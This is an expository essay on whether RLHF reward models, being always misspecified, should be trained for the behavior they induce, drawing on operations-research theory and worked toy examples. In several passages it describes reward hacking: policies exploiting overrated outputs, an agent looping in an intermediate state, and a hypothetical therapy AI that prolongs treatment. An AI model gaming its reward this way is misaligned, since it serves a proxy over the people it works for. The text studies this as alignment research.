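# Whether reward models, being always misspecified, should be trained for the behavior they induce

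## The argument and the terms it uses

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs as a proxy for what people value. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and Meta used to train Llama 2. In RLHF, people compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimizer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score well.

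A reward model's scores never match human values exactly, and training against those scores reinforces their errors as readily as the parts that are right. One response is to judge a reward model by the behavior of the system trained with it, rather than by how well it agrees with the human comparisons. On this view, developers should accept a reward model that predicts people's choices less well if the system it trains behaves better.

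### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts with a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then tuned on answers people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that a model could copy. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers ask people to choose.

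Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The participant preferred the second answer, but the label does not record why. The reason could have been the name, the advice or the fuller reply, and it takes many such labels to tell these explanations apart.

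To get from labels to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

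where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of three points gives 95 percent. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

Fitting the reward model means choosing $\theta$ so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. With $n$ comparisons, that amounts to minimizing the log-likelihood loss

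$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The reward model is often a language model itself. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. For a language model, it is the distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The optimizer is whatever procedure turns the reward model into a policy. In policy gradient methods, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training.

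Developers who use policy gradients commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the language model as it stood before this stage. The optimizer then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The scores dominate when $\beta$ is small, and the policy stays closer to the reference as $\beta$ grows.

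### Ground truth, regret and misspecification

The ground-truth reward $r^*(x,y)$ is the score an output would get if human values were known exactly. Nobody can look it up, and in experiments researchers let a hidden function play its part. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set up the problem in these terms. A designer has a true reward function, an agent maximizes a proxy for it, and what matters in the end is the true reward of the policy that the proxy leads to. Written for language models, the value of a policy is

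$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the reward model but badly on the ground-truth reward. In language models, it often appears as long, repetitive or overdone answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not.

Regret is the ground-truth value lost by a decision compared with the best one available, here $V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best available policy. What is available depends on the decision class, which is the set of options, constraints and situations among which the optimizer chooses. For a chatbot, it covers the prompts users send, the responses the model could give, and any limit on how far the policy may drift. The same reward model can have a different regret under a different decision class.

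Misspecification is a property of a family of models. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, call a family well-specified if some setting of its parameters equals the truth and misspecified if none does. For reward models, "equals" has to mean equal up to a constant for each prompt, because comparisons reveal only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Collecting more comparisons will fix a poor estimate but not a misspecified family.

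### Two ways to choose the parameters

Fit-first training is the procedure described so far. It chooses the parameters that best explain the judgments and leaves the rest to the optimizer:

$$\theta_{\text{fit}} = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Decision-aware training looks past the scores to what the optimizer does with them. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy that the optimizer produces from $r_\theta$. Then

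$$\theta_{\text{dec}} = \arg\max_\theta \; V(\pi_\theta).$$

A toy case shows how much the reward model that best fits human comparisons can differ from the one that induces the best behavior. Suppose a system can give a short, a medium or a long answer, worth 1, 2 and −1 by the ground-truth reward. The reward model depends only on length and scores the three answers $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $3\theta$. No value of $\theta$ ranks the medium answer strictly first, so this family of reward models is misspecified. Nine in ten comparisons are between the short and medium answers, because the system seldom writes long ones, and the rest are between the medium and long answers. People choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the ground-truth reward implies.

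With unlimited data, fit-first training settles at $\theta \approx 0.68$, since the longer answer usually wins. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring answer then always gives long answers, with a regret of 3. Decision-aware training settles on a negative $\theta$. This reward model ranks the pair wrongly in nine out of ten comparisons, but the system gives short answers and the regret falls to 1.

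The second objective comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation, where a forecast usually matters only for the decision it feeds. Elmachtoub and colleagues follow the field in calling fit-first training "estimate-then-optimize" (ETO) and decision-aware training "integrated estimation-optimization" (IEO). Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) lists several more names, including "task-based learning" and "smart predict-then-optimize". In the standard inventory example, an empty shelf costs a shop more than an unsold item. If the shop trains its forecast for the order it has to place, the forecast will approximate a high quantile of demand rather than the average.

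Reinforcement learning had a version of this idea before RLHF. In the optimal reward problem, the designer has an objective reward and gives the agent a separate one, tuned so that the agent's behavior maximizes the objective reward. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes one method for this, which adjusts the agent's reward parameters by gradient ascent while the agent runs.

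Recent work on RLHF formulates the same structure as a bilevel program, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another. In *PARL* (2023), the lower level learns a policy for given reward parameters, and an upper "designer level" evaluates that policy and adjusts the parameters. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) describes a game in which a leader designs a reward so that the follower's best response is the behavior the leader wants. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this type on a small language model that had to write happy tweets, and it reached a substantially better solution than comparable methods. The proposal to train reward models for behavior therefore applies to RLHF directly and not only by analogy, though the language-model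 trials are still small.

### The argument in four premises

The case for decision-aware training of reward models runs as follows.

1. Every reward model is misspecified.
2. A misspecified reward model must err somewhere, and the training loss decides where.
3. A decision-aware loss puts the errors where they cost least.
4. Developers can compute that loss, and its benefit survives in deployment.

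Therefore, developers should train reward models for the behavior they induce.

Premise 1 is mostly a claim about human values. Marklund and colleagues start from the view that human preferences are "too complex to codify", and so AI systems operate with misspecified objectives. Replacing human judgment with automatic checks does not obviously help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, count unit tests for code among the imperfect rewards, because no set of tests covers everything a program should do. One objection to the premise is that misspecification is relative to a family of models, and a large neural network may be able to represent a function close enough to the truth for any practical purpose. It is also unclear what the truth would be, because people disagree. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should aim at average preferences, those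 of a subgroup or those of one person.

The first half of premise 2 is close to a truism, since if no setting of the parameters is right, every setting is wrong about something. The argument's force comes from the second half. The log-likelihood loss is an average over the comparisons in the dataset, so training uses the model's limited flexibility to fit the kinds of output that are common there. An optimizer may favor outputs that are rare there. In the toy case, long answers were rare in the data but became the only thing the system produced.

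Many errors, however, change no decision. Setting $\theta$ to 5 in the toy case would fit the comparisons far worse than 0.68 but give the same behavior. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies conditions under which standard learning algorithms still choose well with a highly misspecified model of the rewards. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors even speed up learning, because a low score for a mediocre answer can keep the policy from getting stuck on it. If errors like these are common, premise 2 is true but little follows from it.

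Premise 3 has theoretical support. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) states that decision-aware learning has the most to offer in misspecified settings, and that most of its advantage disappears when the model family contains the truth. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a broad class of problems.

The objection is that "cost least" has no meaning until someone specifies the options and the optimizer. If the long answer is removed from the toy case, the fit-first model becomes the better one, because it now picks the medium answer, with no regret, while the decision-aware model still picks the short one. The optimizer matters just as much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every output correctly can make policy gradient training arbitrarily slow if it scores the policy's typical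 outputs too close together. This supports decision-aware training by showing that agreement with human rankings is not enough, but it also means that a reward model tuned to one starting policy may work poorly for another.

Premise 4 makes two claims, and the argument needs both. Computing the loss is a problem because the formula for $\theta_{\text{dec}}$ depends on the ground-truth reward $r^*$ through $V$. In the operations research setting of Elmachtoub and colleagues, the cost function is known and only the distribution of outcomes is unknown, so a planner can calculate what any decision would have cost on past data. A developer of language models does not know the ground-truth reward, which is why they use a reward model. They would need some other measure of good behavior, and the objection is about where that measure would come from.

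Training a reward model this way also takes a lot of computation. Every change to the reward parameters changes the policy and therefore the outputs that someone must evaluate, so a fixed set of judgments gathered beforehand is not enough. Zeng and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best one, but the number of samples in their guarantee grows roughly a thousandfold each time the permitted error halves.

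*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how a reward can lead to the right behavior in the scenarios its designer thought of and checked, but to the wrong behavior in a new one after deployment. Gans (2026) reaches a related conclusion from economics in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Training a predictor with particular preferences built in can lose information that no later adjustment will restore, so when objectives may shift, Gans would train for accuracy and apply the preferences afterwards. He makes an exception when the people or systems using the predictions cannot be relied on to choose well with them.

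One could also accept all four premises and still dispute the conclusion. If behavior is the target, developers could train the policy directly on the comparisons, as direct preference optimization does, instead of training a separate reward model.

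## Whether every reward model is misspecified

To say that every reward model is misspecified is to say that each would still have errors with unlimited data. This can happen because the family of functions the model is chosen from is too small to contain the ground-truth reward, because developers have misunderstood how people's choices relate to their values, or because those values do not fit on a single scale. Decision-aware training deals with each of these problems very differently.

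### A family that is too small

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, separate the error due to limited data from the error due to a limited family. Let $l(r)$ be the average log-likelihood of people's choices under a reward $r$ with unlimited data, and $\hat{l}(r)$ the same average over the comparisons collected so far. If $\hat{r}$ is the best-fitting reward in a family $\mathcal{F}$, then

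$$l(r^*) - l(\hat{r}) \;\le\; 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\big|l(r)-\hat{l}(r)\big| \;+\; \inf_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\big[l(r^*)-l(r)\big].$$

The first term shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second is the distance from the ground-truth reward to the nearest member of the family, and data has no effect on it.

In the earlier toy case of short, medium and long answers, the second term was positive because the scores could only rise or fall steadily with length. Adding a parameter for the square of the length makes the second term zero. If $L$ is 1, 2 and 3 for the three lengths, the score $7L - 2L^2$ is 5, 6 and 3, which equals the ground-truth reward up to a constant. With unlimited data, fit-first training would find this function and the system would give medium answers, with no regret.

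Large networks can have billions of parameters. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true reward is smooth enough and the network grows with the data, the regret from picking the highest-scoring option tends to zero. However, their upper bound on the regret falls slowly, roughly as $N^{-s/(d+2s)}$ when people clearly prefer the best option, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ the smoothness of the reward and $d$ the number of input dimensions. With $s=1$ and only ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. Actual regret may fall much faster than the bound. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the correct formula linking rewards to choices.

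Marklund and colleagues come at the question from the other side in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Having called preferences too complex to codify, they count the bits that a designer would have to convey. Suppose the designer sends a message $M$ of $k$ bits about the true reward $r^*$, and the proxy $\hat{r}$ depends on $r^*$ only through that message. Then

$$k \;\ge\; H(M) \;\ge\; I(M;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; I(r^*;\hat{r}).$$

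Here $H(M)$ is the entropy of the message, and the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. A message of $k$ bits has at most $2^k$ possible forms, so its entropy is at most $k$. The proxy cannot carry more information about the message than the message contains, and processing the message cannot add information about $r^*$. If the message's length can vary, its average is at least $I - \log_2(I+1) - \log_2 e$, where $I$ stands for $I(r^*;\hat{r})$. This bound is nearly as strict. For example, a proxy that shares a million bits with the true reward requires a message averaging at least 999,978 bits.

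Each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit of information about human values, so a million comparisons supply at most a million bits, provided the choice of pairs reveals nothing about those values. This bound limits what a reward model can learn from the data. A similar bound limits what the model family can represent. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters occupies 112 billion bits, and if human values contain more information than that, a network of this size cannot reproduce them exactly.

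Nobody knows whether human values are too complex for a reward model to learn from human comparisons. Marklund and colleagues assume that values are complex without measuring how complex. They suggest that a safe objective for a very capable coding agent could take millions or billions of terabytes to specify, as part of an argument that such optimizers tend toward catastrophe. But their main theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards, but still no generalization from one group to another. Human values seem more regular than this. A network that has learned that people dislike false medical advice can make some guess about what they think of false legal advice. Reward models also usually start from language models trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so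 the comparisons are only part of the information they get about human values.

Probably no network represents the true reward exactly, but the gap may be too small to matter. Decision-aware training can move this kind of error to outputs that the optimizer will not choose, though larger networks have less of it to move.

Larger networks have not solved the problem of predicting human choices, though. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest model improved consistently with more data on test questions with well-defined answers. But more data did not lower the test loss for models of any size when they predicted which of two answers users of the website Chatbot Arena had chosen. This may only show that people disagree, in which case even a perfect reward model could not predict every choice. It could also mean that the formula connecting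 rewards to choices is wrong.

### Choices that developers misread

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a small example of the effect a wrong formula can have. An agent moves between three states. The common state gives zero reward. From there the agent can try to reach an intermediate state, and each try succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The intermediate state gives a reward of $-1$ per step, but from there the agent can reach a goal state, which gives a reward of $M$, and then return to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely.

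With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the best policy always moves on. It spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so it earns $(20-1)/17 \approx 1.12$ per step.

People now compare pairs of single steps that begin in the same state. They judge each step by its prospects, which is to say by the value of the state it leads to: the reward they expect from there on under the best policy, measured against the long-run average. The intermediate state is unpleasant, but they favor it over the common state because the goal comes next. The developer, however, assumes that people judge each step by the immediate reward of the state it leads to. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value of each state, up to a constant:

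| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward goes to the intermediate state and stays there. It collects 16.8 per step under the learned reward, compared with 2.1 for moving on. It gets −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible average and worse than never leaving the common state. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, a threshold of about 1.08 here.

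A larger network would not help, because the reward model already has a free parameter for every state, so it can represent the true reward, and it predicts the choices perfectly. More data would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. With these numbers, the agent stays in the intermediate state even if the learned reward is only 13 percent value and 87 percent true reward.

Something similar happened in practice when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose developers learn its reward from comparisons of therapy transcripts. Therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute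 or so. If the learned reward favors that first step for its own sake, the system may repeat it forever, because curing the patient would end the reward.

There is evidence that people do judge by prospects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) finds that formulas that account for what a sequence leaves possible, or for how far it falls short of the best decisions, fit a dataset of human preferences better than the usual sum of rewards. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers another kind of misreading, in which a robot is mistaken about which options a person could see. If the robot believes that someone passed over a cheaper product they never noticed, it will draw the wrong lesson from the purchase. In the worst case, it infers the opposite of what the person wants.

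Decision-aware training does not correct this if the measure of good behavior comes from the same misread choices. In the three-state example, a developer who uses the learned rewards to evaluate policies will conclude that staying in the intermediate state is best. The decision-aware loss would then be lowest for the policy with the worst true reward. Correcting the mistake would require evidence from another source, such as a record of how often the agent reached the goal.

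The direct remedy is a better formula for how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes one in which people add the value of the final state to the rewards along the way. A learner that uses this formula recovers a reward matching people's preferences whether they judge by prospects or only by the rewards shown. The same paper gives an example in which a different, more elaborate formula leads to a misaligned reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead uses training and interface design to get people to choose the way a given formula assumes.

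### Values that do not fit on one scale

Both problems so far presuppose that there is a true reward to miss. In reinforcement learning, this assumption goes by the name of the reward hypothesis: any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when it holds. They describe goals as preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to possible histories of events. Write $A \succsim B$ when lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$. The conditions are:

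1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
3. **Independence.** $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
4. **Continuity.** If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
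5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Placing the same event $t$ before both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, and they guarantee a numerical score for each complete history. The fifth lets that score break down into rewards for single events. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ such that the score $u$ of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

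$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

and the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected score.

The fifth condition can fail for ordinary goals. Suppose a system acts once in each of two situations, and the only goal is that its two actions differ. No pair of separate rewards can express this goal, because the better action in the second situation depends on what the system did in the first. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a general result that every finite environment of the standard kind has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward for single steps can express. Letting the reward depend on both actions together solves the problem in this example. A reward model that scores a complete response already does something like this, so the first four conditions matter more for language models.

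Completeness is doubtful for values such as justice and mercy, since a person may be unable to rank two outcomes yet not consider them equally good. Comparison data would not reveal this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people state a preference between two answers and do not let them say that the answers are incomparable.

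*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed rule for weighing several goals turns them into one number. Limits on averages are harder to accommodate. Suppose an assistant should be as useful as possible, provided that its average safety score is not negative. Plan A has a usefulness of 5 and a safety score of 0. Plan B has 10 and −1, so it breaks the limit and A is better. Now let a coin toss decide between the chosen plan and plan C, which has a usefulness of 0 and a safety score of 1. The gamble with A averages 2.5 and 0.5, and the gamble with B averages 5 and 0. Both respect the limit, so the gamble with B is now better because it is more useful. Independence forbids this reversal, and Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example in which continuity fails as well. A designer could avoid the reversal by attaching a fixed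 penalty to each unsafe outcome, but that is a different goal from keeping the average within a limit.

Transitivity is most likely to fail when many people's preferences are combined. Suppose a third of people rank three answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$ in that order, a third rank them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and a third rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Then two thirds prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$, which is a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, a reward model can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. With three answers, about 6 percent of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches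 1 exponentially fast.

The last result assumes that people's rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, in which no answer is more than a fixed factor more attractive than another. Real prompts often have answers that nearly everyone rejects. One answer can also beat all the mediocre answers in a cycle, although such a winner becomes rare too under the same assumptions. Developers do not have to follow majorities. If each person's values fit on a scale, any fixed weighting of those scales yields a single reward, though someone has to choose the weights.

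Inconsistent choices do not by themselves show that values are inconsistent. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from the behavior that results from pursuing them. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may be making mistakes, in which case the developer needs a better account of how people choose. But if the values themselves fail one of the first four conditions, it is unclear what a decision-aware loss should minimize. Regret is measured against the best available decision, and in the example of the three answers majority preference does not identify one, because whichever answer the system gives, two thirds of people would rather have another. Developers can still compute regret once they choose a scale, such as average satisfaction, but the result then depends on that choice as well as on the system's behavior.

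### How large the error is

Even if every reward model is misspecified, the errors might be tiny. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much a slightly wrong model of human behavior can distort a reward learned from demonstrations. They first show that the distortion can be large. When actions are continuous, then for any dataset, some human behavior arbitrarily close to the assumed behavior makes the squared error in the reward parameters exceed half its largest possible value. Their construction changes the behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

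Their second result rules out such constructions by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a parameter increases cannot become more likely again as the parameter increases further. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde{\pi}(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

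where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the true and the learned reward parameters, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are people's actual and assumed behavior in state $s$, and $c$ measures the strength of the concavity. Halving the error in the account of human behavior halves the bound. In simple grid worlds and the game *Lunar Lander*, including a test with human demonstrations, small errors in that account did not lead to large errors in the reward.

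Larger mistakes about people do matter. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), the learner inferred the reward much less accurately when it treated every person as noisily rational than when it knew their type of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk toward a small reward because they do not see a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes they are far-sighted concludes that the larger reward is worth little.

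Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward rather than in the resulting behavior, because some environments greatly amplify small disagreements about rewards. Optimizers can also amplify these disagreements, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF, by concentrating on the outputs that a reward model overrates most. In the three-state example, where the true rewards span 21 points, the mixture with 13 percent value misjudges the intermediate state by 2.3 points, and the agent ends up with the worst possible average. Overrating the goal by 20 points would not have changed the agent's behavior.

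## What is proved about fitting first and training for the decision

Decision-aware training was the better method in the toy case of short, medium and long answers, but it is not the only way to repair such an error. An even smaller case, with two actions and a one-parameter reward model, shows the alternatives. Let a feature $x$ be 1 for action A and −1 for action B. The ground-truth reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the reward model scores an action as $r_\theta(x) = \theta x$. People rate the actions one at a time, and 80 percent of the ratings are for A. Least squares then minimizes

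$$0.8\,(1-\theta)^2 + 0.2\,(2+\theta)^2,$$

which gives $\theta = 0.4$. Action A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.4, so the system chooses A, with a regret of 1. Any negative $\theta$ would have led it to choose B. Setting $\theta$ to −0.1, for example, raises the average squared error from 1.44 to 1.69 but lowers the regret to zero.

Decision-aware training would give a negative $\theta$, but so would least squares on a better dataset. If a share $p$ of the ratings are of A, least squares gives $\theta = 3p - 2$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below two thirds. With equal numbers of ratings, $\theta$ is −0.5. Adding an intercept to the model also works, because the score $1.5 - 0.5x$ matches both rewards exactly, and least squares gives this score as long as people have rated both actions. Asking people to compare A with B instead of rating them separately has the same effect as adding an intercept,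 because a constant cancels out of a comparison.

Balancing the data requires ratings of an action that the system seldom chooses, and adding an intercept requires a correct guess about what the model lacks. Decision-aware training requires neither, but the developer has to be able to measure how good the chosen action was. It also gives no estimate of how much better B is, because every negative $\theta$ has the same regret. That estimate could matter if a third action became available.

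Liu gives a similar example from route planning. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a condition $x$ between 0 and 8, such as the weather. A driver who relies on the line that best fits past costs would switch routes at $x = 4$, although the true costs cross near $x = 1$. A line that fits much worse puts the switch in about the right place. Liu also concludes that data from near the crossing are more useful than data from above $x = 4$, where the best route is already clear. This supports changing the dataset as an alternative to changing the loss.

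### With unlimited data

In 2023, Elmachtoub and colleagues compared fitting first with training for the decision in a general planning problem. A planner chooses a decision $w$, such as how much stock to order, before learning an outcome $z$, such as demand. The planner knows the cost $c(w,z)$ but not the distribution $P$ of the outcome, and therefore uses a family of distributions $P_\theta$. For each $\theta$, let $w_\theta$ be the decision with the lowest average cost under $P_\theta$. The true average cost of a decision is $v_0(w) = \mathbb{E}_P[c(w,z)]$, the decision that minimizes it is $w^*$, and the regret of $w$ is $v_0(w) - v_0(w^*)$.

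Write $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ and $\theta_{\text{dec}}$ for the parameters that the two methods reach with unlimited data. Fit-first training reaches the member of the family under which the observed outcomes are most probable. Decision-aware training reaches the minimizer of $v_0(w_\theta)$. Their regrets approach

$$\kappa_{\text{fit}} = v_0(w_{\theta_{\text{fit}}}) - v_0(w^*), \qquad \kappa_{\text{dec}} = v_0(w_{\theta_{\text{dec}}}) - v_0(w^*),$$

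and Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that $\kappa_{\text{fit}} \ge \kappa_{\text{dec}} \ge 0$.

The inequality is true almost by definition. Decision-aware training picks the parameter with the lowest true cost in the family, and $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ belongs to that family, so $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ cannot have a lower cost. Most of the proof is needed to show that both methods reach these limits. The same reasoning applies to reward models. If $\theta_{\text{dec}}$ maximizes the ground-truth value of the resulting policy, no other setting of the same parameters can lead to a better policy under the same optimizer.

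This makes the result hard to dispute but not very informative, since it allows the advantage to be zero and puts no upper bound on the remaining regret. In the earlier example of short, medium and long answers, $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$ is 3 and $\kappa_{\text{dec}}$ is 1. In the example with two actions, they are 1 and 0. Sample average approximation, which skips the model and picks the decision that would have done best on past data, has a limiting regret of zero in this setting.

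### When the family contains the truth

If some parameter $\theta_0$ gives the true distribution exactly, both methods converge to it and both regrets tend to zero. What separates them is how fast they get there. Close to $\theta_0$, the regret of an estimate $\hat\theta$ is approximately

$$R(w_{\hat\theta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $v_0(w_\theta)$ at $\theta_0$. There is no first-order term because $\theta_0$ minimizes the cost. Regret is therefore a kind of squared estimation error, which gives more weight to the parameters that affect the decision more.

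With $n$ observations, each method's estimate is approximately normal around $\theta_0$, with covariance $\Sigma/n$. For the two methods,

$$\Sigma_{\text{fit}} = \mathcal{I}^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{dec}} = H^{-1}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_\theta c(w_{\theta_0},z)\big)\,H^{-1}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with $\theta$. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no estimator that is right on average can have a smaller covariance than $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$. Maximum likelihood reaches this bound in large samples, and decision-aware training can at best equal it.

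Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole distribution of regret. In the limit, $n$ times the regret of fit-first training is stochastically dominated by $n$ times the regret of decision-aware training, meaning that the first is no more likely than the second to exceed any given level. The result also holds when the decision is constrained and when it depends on observed features.

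An inventory example shows where the efficiency comes from. Suppose demand for one product is normal with an unknown mean $\theta$ and a standard deviation of 1. Each unit short costs 5 and each unsold unit costs 1. The cheapest order on average is $\theta + 0.97$, the level that demand stays below five times out of six. Fit-first training averages past demand to estimate $\theta$ and adds 0.97. Decision-aware training picks the $\theta$ whose order would have been cheapest in the past, so its order is the level that five sixths of past demands stayed below.

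The variance of the order is about $1/n$ for fit-first training and $2.2/n$ for decision-aware training, so decision-aware training needs about 2.2 times as much data for the same expected regret. This is because the average used in fit-first training reflects how far every observation lies from the center, while the decision-aware order depends only on how many observations fall on each side of it. Liu explains the general effect similarly, saying that turning predictions into decisions and then into costs filters out much of the information in the data.

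But the 0.97 comes from assuming the right standard deviation. If the planner believes it is 3, the added amount is 2.90, and after fit-first training the planner orders 1.93 units too many however much data it has, for a regret of about 1.4. Decision-aware training corrects the order by learning a forecast mean that is 1.93 too low.

### Families that are nearly right

Together, the two theorems imply that fit-first training is better with enough data if the family contains the truth, but that an arbitrarily small misspecification can make decision-aware training better in the limit. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, call this abrupt reversal a "conceptual gap" between theory and practice, because all models are wrong. Read literally, the earlier results would always favor decision-aware training in practice,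 even when the model was almost perfect.

They replace the yes-or-no question of misspecification with measures of its size. One is the decision gap,

$$\delta = \kappa_{\text{fit}} - \kappa_{\text{dec}} = v_0(w_{\theta_{\text{fit}}}) - v_0(w_{\theta_{\text{dec}}}),$$

the extra regret of fit-first training when data are unlimited. With the two actions above, $\delta$ is 1.

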